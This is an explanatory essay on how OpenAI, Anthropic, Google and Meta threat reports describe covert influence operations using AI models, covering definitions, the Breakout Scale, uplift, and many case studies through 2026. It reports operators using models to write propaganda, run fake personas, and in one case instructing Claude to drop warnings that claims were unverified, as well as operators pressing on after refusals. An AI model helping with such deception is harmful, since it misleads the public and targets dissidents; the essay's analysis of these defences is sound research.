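# "Influence operations" in AI companies' threat reports, and whether they show that AI helps propagandists

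## What the term means and where it came from

An influence operation (IO) is an organised effort to sway public opinion or political outcomes. Governments, political parties and firms for hire all run them. The ones that investigators pursue are usually covert, meaning that the people behind them hide who they are or what they intend. Since 2024 several AI companies have published threat reports on these operations, describing misuse that each company found and stopped on its own service. The propagandists in these reports used the companies' models to write posts, translate articles or invent names for fake accounts. It is harder to establish whether AI made them more effective.

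OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, devoted its first full threat report to influence operations (IO) in May 2024. The report, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), described covert IO as attempts to sway opinion or politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". OpenAI used the same definition more than two years later in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), adding only that the attempts are "deceptive".

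Because of the "or" in that phrase, the definition covers a commentator who writes under his own name but conceals that a foreign ministry pays him, since he has hidden his intentions, though not his identity. The message need not be false, so a hundred fake accounts posting accurate unemployment figures can be an IO. A minister who lies on television under her own name is not running a covert one. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) calls its own definition "agnostic to the truth of the message". An election-security briefing from USC (2021) gives the typical case, in which fake accounts promote real news stories so that a candidate seems to have more support than he has. The Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 went further. It hid who was speaking behind a supposed research institute and filled the institute's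 website with genuine scholarship, copied from elsewhere and sometimes credited to the wrong people.

This test suits a company because its staff can establish that an account belongs to someone other than its supposed owner without deciding who is right about Ukraine. But Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021) warned that a good deal of ordinary online activity could fit Facebook's version of the test.

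### Propaganda, disinformation and coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Writers often use IO interchangeably with three related terms, of which propaganda is the broadest. Goldstein and colleagues define propaganda as any deliberate attempt to shape perceptions and direct behaviour in an actor's interest. The definition doesn't require concealment, so it can include the output of a state broadcaster that shows its logo on screen.

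*Information Operations and Facebook* (Weedon, Nuland and Stamos, 2017) defines disinformation as inaccurate or manipulated material that people spread on purpose, and misinformation as such material spread by mistake. Disinformation is a type of content that one person can spread alone, whereas an IO requires organisation and need not include any false statements.

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is Facebook's term for groups of accounts that work together while misleading people about who runs them. It is a rule about conduct on a platform, so a sham think tank with a website but no social media accounts could be an influence operation without breaking it.

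### From the US military to Facebook

The US armed forces used the term "influence operations" for their own activities before it came to mean a threat. US Air Force doctrine of January 2005 treated influence operations as one of three branches of information operations, alongside network warfare and electronic warfare. The branch included psychological operations, military deception and public affairs. The Army had no definition. *Foundations of Effective Influence Operations*, a 2009 study for the Army by the American research institute RAND, defined influence operations as the coordinated use of diplomatic, informational, military, economic and other means to foster attitudes, behaviour or decisions among foreign audiences "that further U.S. interests and objectives". These operations could be open, such as press briefings and public diplomacy, or clandestine.

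The RAND researchers also surveyed theories of how individuals change their minds. They judged that even the best had "relatively modest explanatory power", so they advised planners to test their messages and adjust as they went.

"Influence operations" has no agreed definition. *Improving Influence Operations*, a US military monograph, criticizes doctrine for lacking a single official one. Wanless and Pamment's *How Do You Define a Problem Like Influence?* (2019) reviewed the terms used in industry, government and the media and found no common vocabulary. The abbreviation "IO" is also ambiguous, since the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) uses it for information operations.

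Facebook adopted both terms in a paper of April 2017, after Russia's interference in the 2016 US election. The title uses "information operations", and the glossary has an entry for "Information (or Influence) Operations". The paper defines these as actions by governments or organised non-state groups to distort political sentiment at home or abroad. The operator was now an adversary, and the audience no longer had to be foreign. Weedon and colleagues, who wrote the paper, distinguished such operations from the fake-news trade by motive, since the operators wanted political results and the traders mostly wanted clicks. They also explained that Facebook found the networks by examining how accounts behaved rather than what they published, which was an early form of the concealment test.

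In their 2017 paper, Weedon and colleagues reported that people carried out most of the influence activity on Facebook, although much public discussion at the time blamed bots. They also reported that many of the fake accounts' actions required language skills and a basic knowledge of politics in the target country. A language model might replace that kind of skilled labour.

Regular reports on takedowns followed. Facebook's *May 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) is typical. That month the company removed two networks, with origins in Russia, Sudan and Pakistan, and shared its findings with other companies, researchers, police and policymakers. In the same month, Facebook reviewed its first four years of this work. By then it preferred the term "influence operations", which it defined as "coordinated efforts to manipulate or corrupt public debate for a strategic goal".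 It counted more than 150 of them since 2017, about half run by locals.

### How the term reached AI companies

The term came to AI companies partly through Ben Nimmo, a British researcher. He co-founded the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, and from 2019 to 2021 directed investigations at Graphika, a firm that maps online networks. He then joined Facebook, soon renamed Meta, to lead its intelligence work on influence operations. While there, he and a colleague, Eric Hutchins, wrote *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (2023), which proposed a common model for analysing online threats so that investigators in different organisations could compare findings. In 2024 he moved to OpenAI as an investigator, and OpenAI's first report came out that May. It had the features of a Facebook takedown report: named operations, countries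 of origin, a list of tactics, and threat indicators that the company shared with its peers. It also rated none of the five operations above two on a six-point scale that Nimmo had devised.

OpenAI was interested in the subject well before that. In 2020 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, got early access to GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model. Renée DiResta, who worked there, recalls in *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, that the model's usefulness to propagandists quickly became clear. In October 2021 the Observatory, OpenAI and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop with 30 experts, which led to the paper by Goldstein and colleagues.

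They arranged their predictions under three headings, borrowed from the disinformation researcher Camille François:

- Actors. Cheaper text would draw in more propagandists, of more kinds, and give an edge to firms for hire that automated their writing.
- Behaviour. Campaigns would grow, existing tactics such as trying out a message on several platforms would cost less, and new ones would appear, among them chatbots that work on one person at a time.
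- Content. Messages would become more credible and persuasive, above all where the propagandist knew the target's language or culture poorly. They would also be harder to detect, because investigators often catch networks by their copied-and-pasted text and a model can word every post differently.

The argument about cost comes with a small calculation. Suppose a writer produces L_h posts an hour, a reviewer can check L_r machine-written posts an hour, both earn the same wage, and a share p of the machine's posts is good enough to use. If running the model costs next to nothing, the machine-assisted campaign is cheaper whenever

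L_r / L_h > 1 / p

If one in five AI-generated posts is usable, generating and reviewing them is cheaper than writing posts by hand only if a reviewer can read more than five in the time it takes to write one. At a wage of $10 an hour, a person who writes ten posts an hour produces them for a dollar each. A reviewer who checks a hundred posts an hour finds twenty usable ones, at fifty cents each. The condition is easy to meet, and it gets easier as models improve and a larger share of their posts is usable. But this calculation leaves out readership, and halving the cost of a post doesn't help an account that nobody follows.

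In a January 2023 paper, Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident that language models would be useful to propagandists, but said it was unclear exactly how they would be used. They warned that clicks and shares are poor measures of influence. They also said nobody yet knew when easy-to-use text generators would reach the public. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few weeks before the paper appeared.

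### The Breakout Scale

The scale in OpenAI's reports dates from Nimmo's time at Graphika. *The Breakout Scale*, his 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, sorts operations into six categories according to how far their material spreads beyond where the operators placed it. He added worked examples in a 2022 chapter for the Carnegie Endowment.

| Category | Criterion (2020) | Example (mostly from the 2022 chapter) |
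|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that repost one another and that no one else reposts |
| Two | Several platforms but one community, or one platform but several communities | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on more than 300 sites and rarely drew a response |
| Three | Several social media platforms and several communities | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network, once influencers in four places began to share it in late 2020 |
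| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the UK opposition, presenting documents that Secondary Infektion had leaked |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that an operation called Indian Chronicles had run |

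A "community" here is a group of like-minded people who get their news from a common source, such as a Facebook group or a local paper. The scale counts communities regardless of their size, so a partisan page with thousands of followers can be in Category One if its posts never spread beyond people who already agree with it.

A hypothetical campaign shows how the rating rises. A foreign government wants its neighbour to cancel a contract for a new port, so it hires a firm to pose as local residents. The campaign starts in Category One, with twenty fake accounts on X that claim dredging will poison the fishing grounds and repost one another. It moves to Category Two when the firm copies the posts to Facebook and Telegram, where again only its own accounts respond. It reaches Category Three when a fishermen's group on Facebook and a circle of environmentalists on X share the claim. A regional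 newspaper then quotes two of the fake residents in an article on local anger. The article doesn't endorse the claim but brings it to people who may never use social media, which puts the campaign in Category Four. The campaign reaches Category Five when a well-known singer repeats the claim to her fans, and Category Six when a parliamentary committee suspends the contract because of it.

Real operations rarely move up the categories in order. Secondary Infektion spent years in Category Two, then went straight to Five with the Corbyn leak, weeks before the 2019 general election. Spamouflage also stayed mostly at Two until Venezuela's foreign minister reposted one of its videos to 1.7 million followers. Nimmo therefore advises rating a long campaign moment by moment. In 2022 he also narrowed the top category, Six. Under the 2020 wording, a call for violence that no one read would have qualified.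 The later version requires an actual effect or a credible risk of one, with specific signs of intent and ability.

The rating in the port story never depended on whether any reader changed her mind. Nimmo designed the scale this way because investigators can see posts and articles immediately but can hardly ever see beliefs. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) presents this as the scale's advantage. The subtitle of the 2020 paper describes the scale as measuring "impact", and OpenAI describes it the same way, but Nimmo's 2022 chapter refers to potential impact. He reasons there that a message has failed if no audience sees it, but that an audience that does see it may still ignore it. A low rating is therefore stronger evidence that an operation failed than a high rating is that it succeeded.

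A low rating can mislead when an operation isn't meant to go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the scale suits campaigns that seek mass attention but works poorly for others. Goldstein and colleagues mention Iranian agents who infiltrated small Israeli WhatsApp groups. They also mention one-to-one chatbots, which they predicted would be just as inconspicuous. Either kind of operation could persuade its few targets and still get the lowest rating.

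Nor does the rating register AI. Had the port campaign's authors written every post by hand, each step would have earned the same category.

### Uplift

Uplift is what an actor can do with AI beyond what the same actor could do without it. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes it as the added capability, or added harm, that comes from using AI. Anthropic's investigators look at speed, scale and depth, and try to judge how much AI changed each.

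That definition comes from the report's section on cyberattacks, where it fits well, because a thief who breaks into forty companies instead of four has done more harm. A propagandist who writes more articles hasn't influenced anyone until people read them. For influence operations, it therefore helps to separate uplift in production from uplift in audience. Uplift in production means more, faster, cheaper or better-written material, or fewer staff for the same work. Uplift in audience means that more real people saw the material or believed it because the operators used AI.

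AI could greatly increase the port campaign's production without increasing its audience. A model might let two employees do the work of ten, saving the client eight salaries, while the posts still circulate only among the firm's own accounts. The model might also increase the audience if its better prose won over the fishermen's group where clumsy prose would have put them off. To show that this had happened, an investigator would need to know how the fishermen would have responded to the clumsy version.

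## What OpenAI's reports found, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI has published threat reports regularly since May 2024, but not all of them deal only with influence operations. The October 2024 report had "deceptive uses of AI" in its title. From February 2025 the titles referred to "malicious uses" instead, as the reports began to cover scams and cyber cases as well as propaganda. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes ten cases, including a probable scam from Cambodia and several deceptive employment schemes. Two of the seven case studies in the October 2025 edition concern influence operations, as do four of the seven in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026).

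OpenAI switched to single-subject reports in mid-2026. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* appeared in June, followed by a report on a Russian campaign in August. The latest, *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, came out on 8 October 2026.

| Date | Title | Influence operations (Breakout category) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations | Bad Grammar, Doppelganger, Spamouflage, IUVM, Zero Zeno (none above Two) |
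| October 2024 | An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI | Several, including Stop News (Three) |
| February 2025 | Disrupting malicious uses of our models | Several, alongside scams |
| June 2025 | Disrupting malicious uses of AI | Several, among ten cases of all kinds |
| October 2025 | Disrupting malicious uses of AI | Nine-emdash Line, and Stop News again |
| February 2026 | Disrupting malicious uses of our models | Trolling Stone and No Bell (both Four), Fish Food (Three), Chinese "cyber special operations" (unrated) |
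| June 2026 | PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US | Tech and Tariffs (One), Data Center Bandwagon (no separate rating) |
| August 2026 | Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia | International Burke Institute (Three) |
| October 2026 | Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations | Dark Clark (Five), Bogus Bylines (Four) |

### May 2024: more text, few readers

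The five operations in OpenAI's first report came from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. All of them used the models to write, and some also used them for programming or research.

- Bad Grammar, a Russian operation that nobody had reported before, worked mainly on Telegram and targeted Ukraine, Moldova, the Baltic states and the United States. Its operators debugged code for a Telegram bot and generated short political comments in Russian and English.
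- Doppelganger, also Russian, generated comments in five languages for X and the humour site 9GAG. It translated and edited articles for its own websites and turned news stories into Facebook posts.
- Spamouflage, the pro-Chinese network, researched activity on social media, wrote posts in languages including Japanese and Korean, and debugged code for databases and websites.
- The International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), an Iranian operation, generated and translated long articles for its website, along with headlines and tags.
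- Zero Zeno was OpenAI's nickname for the activity of STOIC, an Israeli company. It generated articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook, X and associated websites.

OpenAI found that the operators in all five cases generated more text, with fewer language errors, than they could have without AI, much as Goldstein and colleagues had predicted. None relied on AI entirely, and they also posted text they had written themselves and memes copied from elsewhere. Some used the models to reply to their own posts, which made the accounts look popular. They also made careless mistakes, such as publishing the model's refusal messages on social media.

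OpenAI judged, however, that its services had not "meaningfully increased" the operations' "audience engagement or reach". This finding is less secure than the one about production, because OpenAI can see what its models generate but acknowledged that it does not always know how operators distribute the results. Its judgement about audiences depends on the posts that investigators found.

The Russian operation Stop News later had similar results with video, which it posted on YouTube and TikTok channels with an AI newsreader. By August 2025 the YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI (2025) saw no evidence that anyone had reshared the videos or cited them in the media. The operation's core X account had 172 followers.

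### February 2026: status reports from the Chinese police

In February 2026 OpenAI described a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 this person asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister and had criticized human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused to help with the six-part plan, which included posting hostile comments from fake accounts, emailing complaints to Japanese politicians while posing as foreign residents, and stirring up anger over US tariffs to distract from relations with China.

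At the end of the month the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The report mentioned a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", and OpenAI's investigators found the hashtag next to memes about Takaichi on X, Pixiv and Blogspot. Hardly anyone had looked at them. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and no video on a related YouTube channel had more than four. Some evidence had probably disappeared by then, since the user recorded that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

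This user mainly used ChatGPT to edit such status reports, which covered much more than the Takaichi campaign. The police called their work "cyber special operations". According to one draft, 300 operators worked on them in a single province, and other drafts referred to equivalent teams elsewhere. The user described more than 100 tactics and thousands of accounts on Chinese networks and over 300 foreign platforms. Operators filed false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended. They falsely announced the death of a dissident, Jie Lijian, with a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone. Once, they posed as US immigration officials to warn a critic who apparently lived in the United States.

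The teams used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, but mostly with models they ran on their own machines. One monthly report mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI can't block requests to those models or ban their users. In the Takaichi case, ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign, but the campaign started within about two weeks anyway.

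OpenAI could not confirm many of the user's claims, and people who write status reports have a reason to exaggerate their success. Yet even the user's own figures showed little reach. In one update, the user reported more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments.

OpenAI gave the "cyber special operations" no Breakout rating. A rating would have missed much of their purpose, which was to silence particular people. The user claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up. The operators also claimed to have provoked one of them, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. When OpenAI checked, X had restricted his account, but OpenAI could not establish why.

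### What decided the size of the audience

Fish Food, another case in the February 2026 report, offers some evidence on why AI-generated posts succeed or fail. Its operators generated text for Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, and for accounts with no declared connection to it. An operator once generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account. The tweet posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, while the one posted by an account with 827 followers got 57.

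OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI. Small differences in wording are unlikely to explain such a large gap. But ChatGPT wrote all six tweets, so we can't tell from them how handwritten ones would have done on the same accounts. OpenAI put Fish Food at the top of Category Three because its material had spread widely on social media without reaching mainstream news.

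Trolling Stone and No Bell had far fewer followers but reached the low end of Category Four because news sites published their articles. Trolling Stone defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. No Bell praised Russia and criticized Ukraine and the West for readers in Africa. Trolling Stone's Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, and No Bell's largest known Facebook page had about 3,000 followers.

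Many of No Bell's articles appeared under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no credible evidence that he exists, and his photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. His byline was on 53 articles online. The user had asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and sometimes to avoid em-dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing.

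No Bell is better evidence than anything in the 2024 report that AI helps propagandists reach more people, because real news sites ran articles that ChatGPT wrote. The operators still needed a false identity and outlets willing to publish the articles. A competent human could have written them, so the case doesn't show that AI brought the operation readers it would otherwise have missed.

### June 2026: campaigns about AI itself

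The June 2026 report covers two groups of accounts, both probably Chinese, that tried to influence American debates about technology. OpenAI said one of them, Data Center Bandwagon, was probably run by a social media team at a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. Posing as Americans, the operators posted comments and comic strips that blamed AI data centres for higher household electricity bills. They drew on legitimate news stories about capacity auctions, in which power suppliers bid for payments to be available when demand peaks. The team used ChatGPT to write code for automatic logins and to edit a report on building believable Facebook accounts. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li.

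The Tech and Tariffs campaign attacked US trade and technology policy, mostly with short comments and cartoons on X. The operators told ChatGPT to depict Donald Trump but never Xi Jinping. The campaign's accounts also interacted with others that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI thought both sets of accounts probably belonged to the same network, though it had no sign that its models had written the claims about the leak.

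OpenAI put Tech and Tariffs in Category One. It gave Data Center Bandwagon no separate rating but found little authentic engagement with either campaign. Data Center Bandwagon may belong in Category Two by Nimmo's criteria, since OpenAI said its posts appeared on several platforms.

OpenAI has a commercial stake in the data-centre debate because it needs the buildings. A report that links complaints about them to Beijing could make local opponents look like dupes of a foreign government. OpenAI also took a side by calling AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership". Americans had plenty of their own objections to data centres. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* cites a Gallup poll in which more people opposed having a data centre near them than a nuclear power plant.

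OpenAI addressed part of this objection in the report, acknowledging that the operators were exploiting existing concerns about energy prices. It also found no meaningful spread beyond the operators' own activity. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* also noted that OpenAI was not attributing the unpopularity of data centres to China.

OpenAI reported that the campaign had failed, which a company trying to discredit its critics would have little reason to do. That is a good answer to any charge of exaggeration, but it does less to justify devoting a whole report to campaigns that almost nobody noticed. OpenAI explained that the campaigns show which arguments Chinese operators are testing. The company also sells the models, so it benefits from any finding that they bring propagandists few readers.

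### August and October 2026: false institutes and journalists

In August 2026 OpenAI exposed the International Burke Institute, the supposed research body with the copied scholarship, and put the campaign at the low end of Category Three. The campaign had used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute, but not to write the articles on its site. Jessica Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the institute issued an unsigned statement disputing *Le Monde*'s coverage of the findings. Brandt sees the case as evidence that AI is "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing" influence operations.

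Dark Clark, one of the two operations in the October report, also used a fake research institute, but this one had real employees. Its Russian operators worked mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Through a fictitious woman named Mia Clark, they apparently controlled the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that local staff did research for the centre without knowing about the Russian connection. They produced much of what it published.

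The operators also did a good deal in person or by email. They impersonated officials, tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda, and planted false stories in legitimate media (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*).

The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The important exceptions were fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, which ChatGPT helped to produce. Some of these circulated online.

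Fake recordings were among the operation's most successful material. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes one from May 2026, during protests in Bolivia, in which a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this. If ChatGPT wrote the recording's script, it contributed to one of the few claims in these reports that drew a government response.

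OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category Five, the highest rating it had given. Johnson connects the rating to the fact-checks and official denials. Fact-checks in the media would earn only a Four, while a Five requires someone prominent to amplify the claim. A government that denies a rumour contradicts it but also brings it to more people, so a Five is defensible if a denial counts as amplification. On a stricter reading, the operation belongs in Category Four. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), internal reports from the October operations also mentioned a response from a member of the European Parliament. That would support a high rating, but the source is the operatives' own account of their success.

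The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, pitched articles about the war between the United States and Iran under the names of at least seven invented journalists. Its operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, draft the pitches and generate batches of comments in English and Persian. Antoniuk reports that the comments attracted little attention. But about a dozen outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026.

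Those placements meet the criterion for Category Four, although most of the outlets were small or medium-sized and the articles often drew little reaction. One outlet had nearly two million followers on Facebook, but that doesn't show how many people read the operation's articles. The operation placed almost 100 articles in about 15 months, or six or seven a month, which two or three writers could manage without AI. ChatGPT may have helped more by making the English and the pitches acceptable to editors than by increasing output.

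According to NPR, OpenAI found that campaigns aimed at established media seemed to reach more people than those built on fake accounts. The ratings show the same pattern. Tech and Tariffs used ChatGPT to write comments in bulk and stayed in Category One, while Dark Clark used it mainly for internal reports and reached Category Five. According to Antoniuk, OpenAI judged that both October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and used AI to make some of the work easier. Secondary Infektion had reached Category Five in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

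## Other companies' reports, and what case reports cannot show

The operators in OpenAI's reports mostly used ChatGPT to write, translate or edit. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an "influence-as-a-service" operation that also gave Claude some control over fake accounts. The operator, apparently a commercial service with several clients, ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each with its own political persona. The operator used Claude to decide whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, according to what the client wanted, and to write the comments in the persona's language.

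Anthropic identified at least four campaigns, according to The Hacker News (2025). The accounts praised the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business, criticized European regulation, and promoted politicians and development projects in Kenya. These aims would suit a government, but Anthropic did not confirm that one was involved.

Anthropic reported that the fake accounts had engaged with tens of thousands of real ones and that none of their content had gone viral. The first figure is hard to interpret without a count of replies from real users, because a fake account can comment on a real person's post without getting a reply. Anthropic explained that the operator wanted lasting engagement more than viral posts. It called for new ways to evaluate operations that try to build relationships, which the Breakout Scale handles poorly.

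### Three operations from September 2026

Anthropic's report of September 2026 describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its definition of an influence operation is slightly wider than OpenAI's. It covers efforts to manipulate public discourse with intent to "deceive, distort, or covertly influence", which usually involve concealment but don't have to.

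One operation consisted of about 70 fake news sites, which Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. Each site posed as a local newsroom, with invented reporters and a matching X account. More than 250 other fake accounts on X promoted the articles. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalists' work, adding a political slant to suit each country. Sometimes it rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

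Anthropic inferred from the shifting politics that the agency worked for whoever paid. The best clue to a client's identity was the coverage of the Democratic Republic of Congo, which generally supported the government's position on mineral deals and the conflict with Rwanda. This coverage amounted to 318 articles, under 4% of the total, though Anthropic called it a heavy focus. Anthropic could not confirm who had commissioned the articles.

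Most of the articles drew little visible response. Anthropic put the network in Category Two and said it had stopped the operation before it could build a real audience. But the sites were already publishing in September 2025, and the report covers only disruptions from December onwards, so the network had almost three months to find readers, and perhaps much longer. Anthropic's intervention may therefore not be the main reason it had so few.

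The second operation was an election platform aimed at Malaysia. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, which sold access to clients. The operators used Claude to build a system that combined census data with millions of voter records and targeted people in all 222 parliamentary constituencies on race, religion and royalty. The platform managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse. It also produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude refused several requests, once after recognising a document as material for political defamation, but the operators kept building the platform.

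The platform's dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official. Anthropic couldn't verify these numbers, and even correct numbers would be weak evidence of public opinion, because the platform existed partly to inflate them. In one request, the operators asked for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. A client could buy many such views without reaching any voters. Anthropic found no evidence that the material had spread to real communities and placed the operation in Category Two.

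Four Claude users worked as writers and editors for Russian state media outlets such as Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT, which already had an audience. One, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, turned local news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles, and spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025. Another wrote Spanish articles for Sputnik and for a supposedly independent Telegram channel. A third wrote captions, headlines and voiceover scripts for live broadcasts, and at least one of these went on air.

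Sputnik doesn't hide that it is Russian. Part of the deception was passing a claim through several outlets so that it seemed independently confirmed. In one case the operator told Claude to drop its warnings that claims were unverified and present the claims as confirmed.

The published items that Anthropic could match to Claude's output ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to broadcast copy. Anthropic could not determine how much of the outlets' total output had passed through Claude, and it did not rate these operations.

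| Operation | Category | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Four | Daily FM broadcasts, with further spread through Telegram and local news outlets |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Three | Several platforms, including channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards |
| Fake news supporting the Awami League in Bangladesh | Three | Matching videos on several channels and platforms |
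| UAE campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Three | Activity on several social media platforms |
| LKM's fake news sites | Two | No spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts |
| Malaysian election platform | Two | Several platforms, but no spread to real communities |
| Iranian opposition network linked to the exiled group MEK | Two | Several platforms, but only the network's own media and accounts |
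| Pro-government posts in Kenya | One | One platform, with no real people reached |
| Russian state-media desks | None | None given |

### Claims about staff and evidence about readers

Anthropic made strong claims about how much labour Claude saved. It judged that the state-media users produced as much as a whole team of trained editors normally would. It said the Iranian institutions would have needed a fully staffed office to write their campaign plans, manuals and lists of targets without Claude. In Bangladesh, one person wrote a program that used Claude to generate headlines, invented stories and image prompts in fixed batches. The program produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories.

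These claims of uplift in production are plausible, but Anthropic compared the operators with an imagined team. It did not report how many people had done the work before or how many the operators no longer needed. Some of its own evidence suggests that staff remained important. One Iranian institution ran a "content factory" with dozens of activists and paid to promote its material on more than 100 channels. In the Central African Republic, the Russian operator evidently still needed journalists, since it used Claude to write employment contracts and score the radio station's journalists, then asked which of them to keep. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to believe that Claude can do a team's work, since that is much of what its customers pay for.

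Anthropic was far more cautious about audiences. Most of the content it found had attracted little or no genuine engagement, and the widest reach came through state media, including FM radio, satellite and shortwave radio, and television. According to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary company Wagner founded and funded the station in the Central African Republic, Radio Lengo Songo. The station dates from 2017, years before Claude existed, so AI cannot explain how it first found listeners.

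The Kenyan operator generated posts in batches of 50. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator used the same template to advertise shops, which suggests that the political campaign was ordinary marketing work for a different client.

### Google and Meta

Google usually calls these campaigns "information operations", while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta prefer "influence operations". *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published by Google Threat Intelligence Group in November, announced a new phase in cyberattacks, in which attackers used AI not only to be more productive but also in new kinds of malware.

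Google did not find a similar change in propaganda. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported that propagandists used AI for research, writing, coding and adapting material to local audiences. None of this had produced "breakthrough capabilities", and Google had not found the resulting content in circulation. It did see operators getting better at building their own tools. Separately, it found that a pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload had probably cloned the voices of real journalists for doctored videos. The campaign had long used the branding of media organisations, so the cloned voices improved an existing tactic.

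*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google's assessment had changed little by September. AI had made translation, writing and the invention of personas more productive, but Google had not seen anyone successfully deploy interactive AI bots in a live influence campaign. That is difficult to reconcile with Anthropic's 2025 case, in which Claude chose how fake accounts responded to real people, unless "successfully" means that the bots had to influence someone, or Google could not see that operation.

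Meta runs the platforms on which many campaigns appear, so it can see more of their audience. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) found some use of generative AI in every network of coordinated inauthentic behaviour it described. Some operators used it only for profile photos, while others had automated much of their production. Meta said this was a clear change from a year earlier. Meta still found the networks through their behaviour and technical traces, much as Facebook had in 2017.

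The sizes of their followings varied enormously:

- Freelancers in France and Spain, probably working for Russians, had about 184,200 followers on Facebook Pages aimed at France and several African countries.
- An Israeli influence-for-hire operation had about 248,000 followers on Instagram. Its automated accounts posted AI-generated comments to make the main accounts look popular.
- The International Burke Institute, the Russian front that OpenAI had exposed, had about 200 followers on Facebook Pages and another 200 on Instagram.

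If all these networks used AI, its use alone can't explain why one had about 900 times as many Facebook followers as another. Money may explain part of the difference. The freelancers spent around $21,400 on advertising and attracted followers with patriotic adverts before showing them political posts. But the Burke network spent about $6,400 and had almost no followers. Follower counts also don't measure how many real people read the posts, since some followers may be fake.

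### Whether the ratings are comparable

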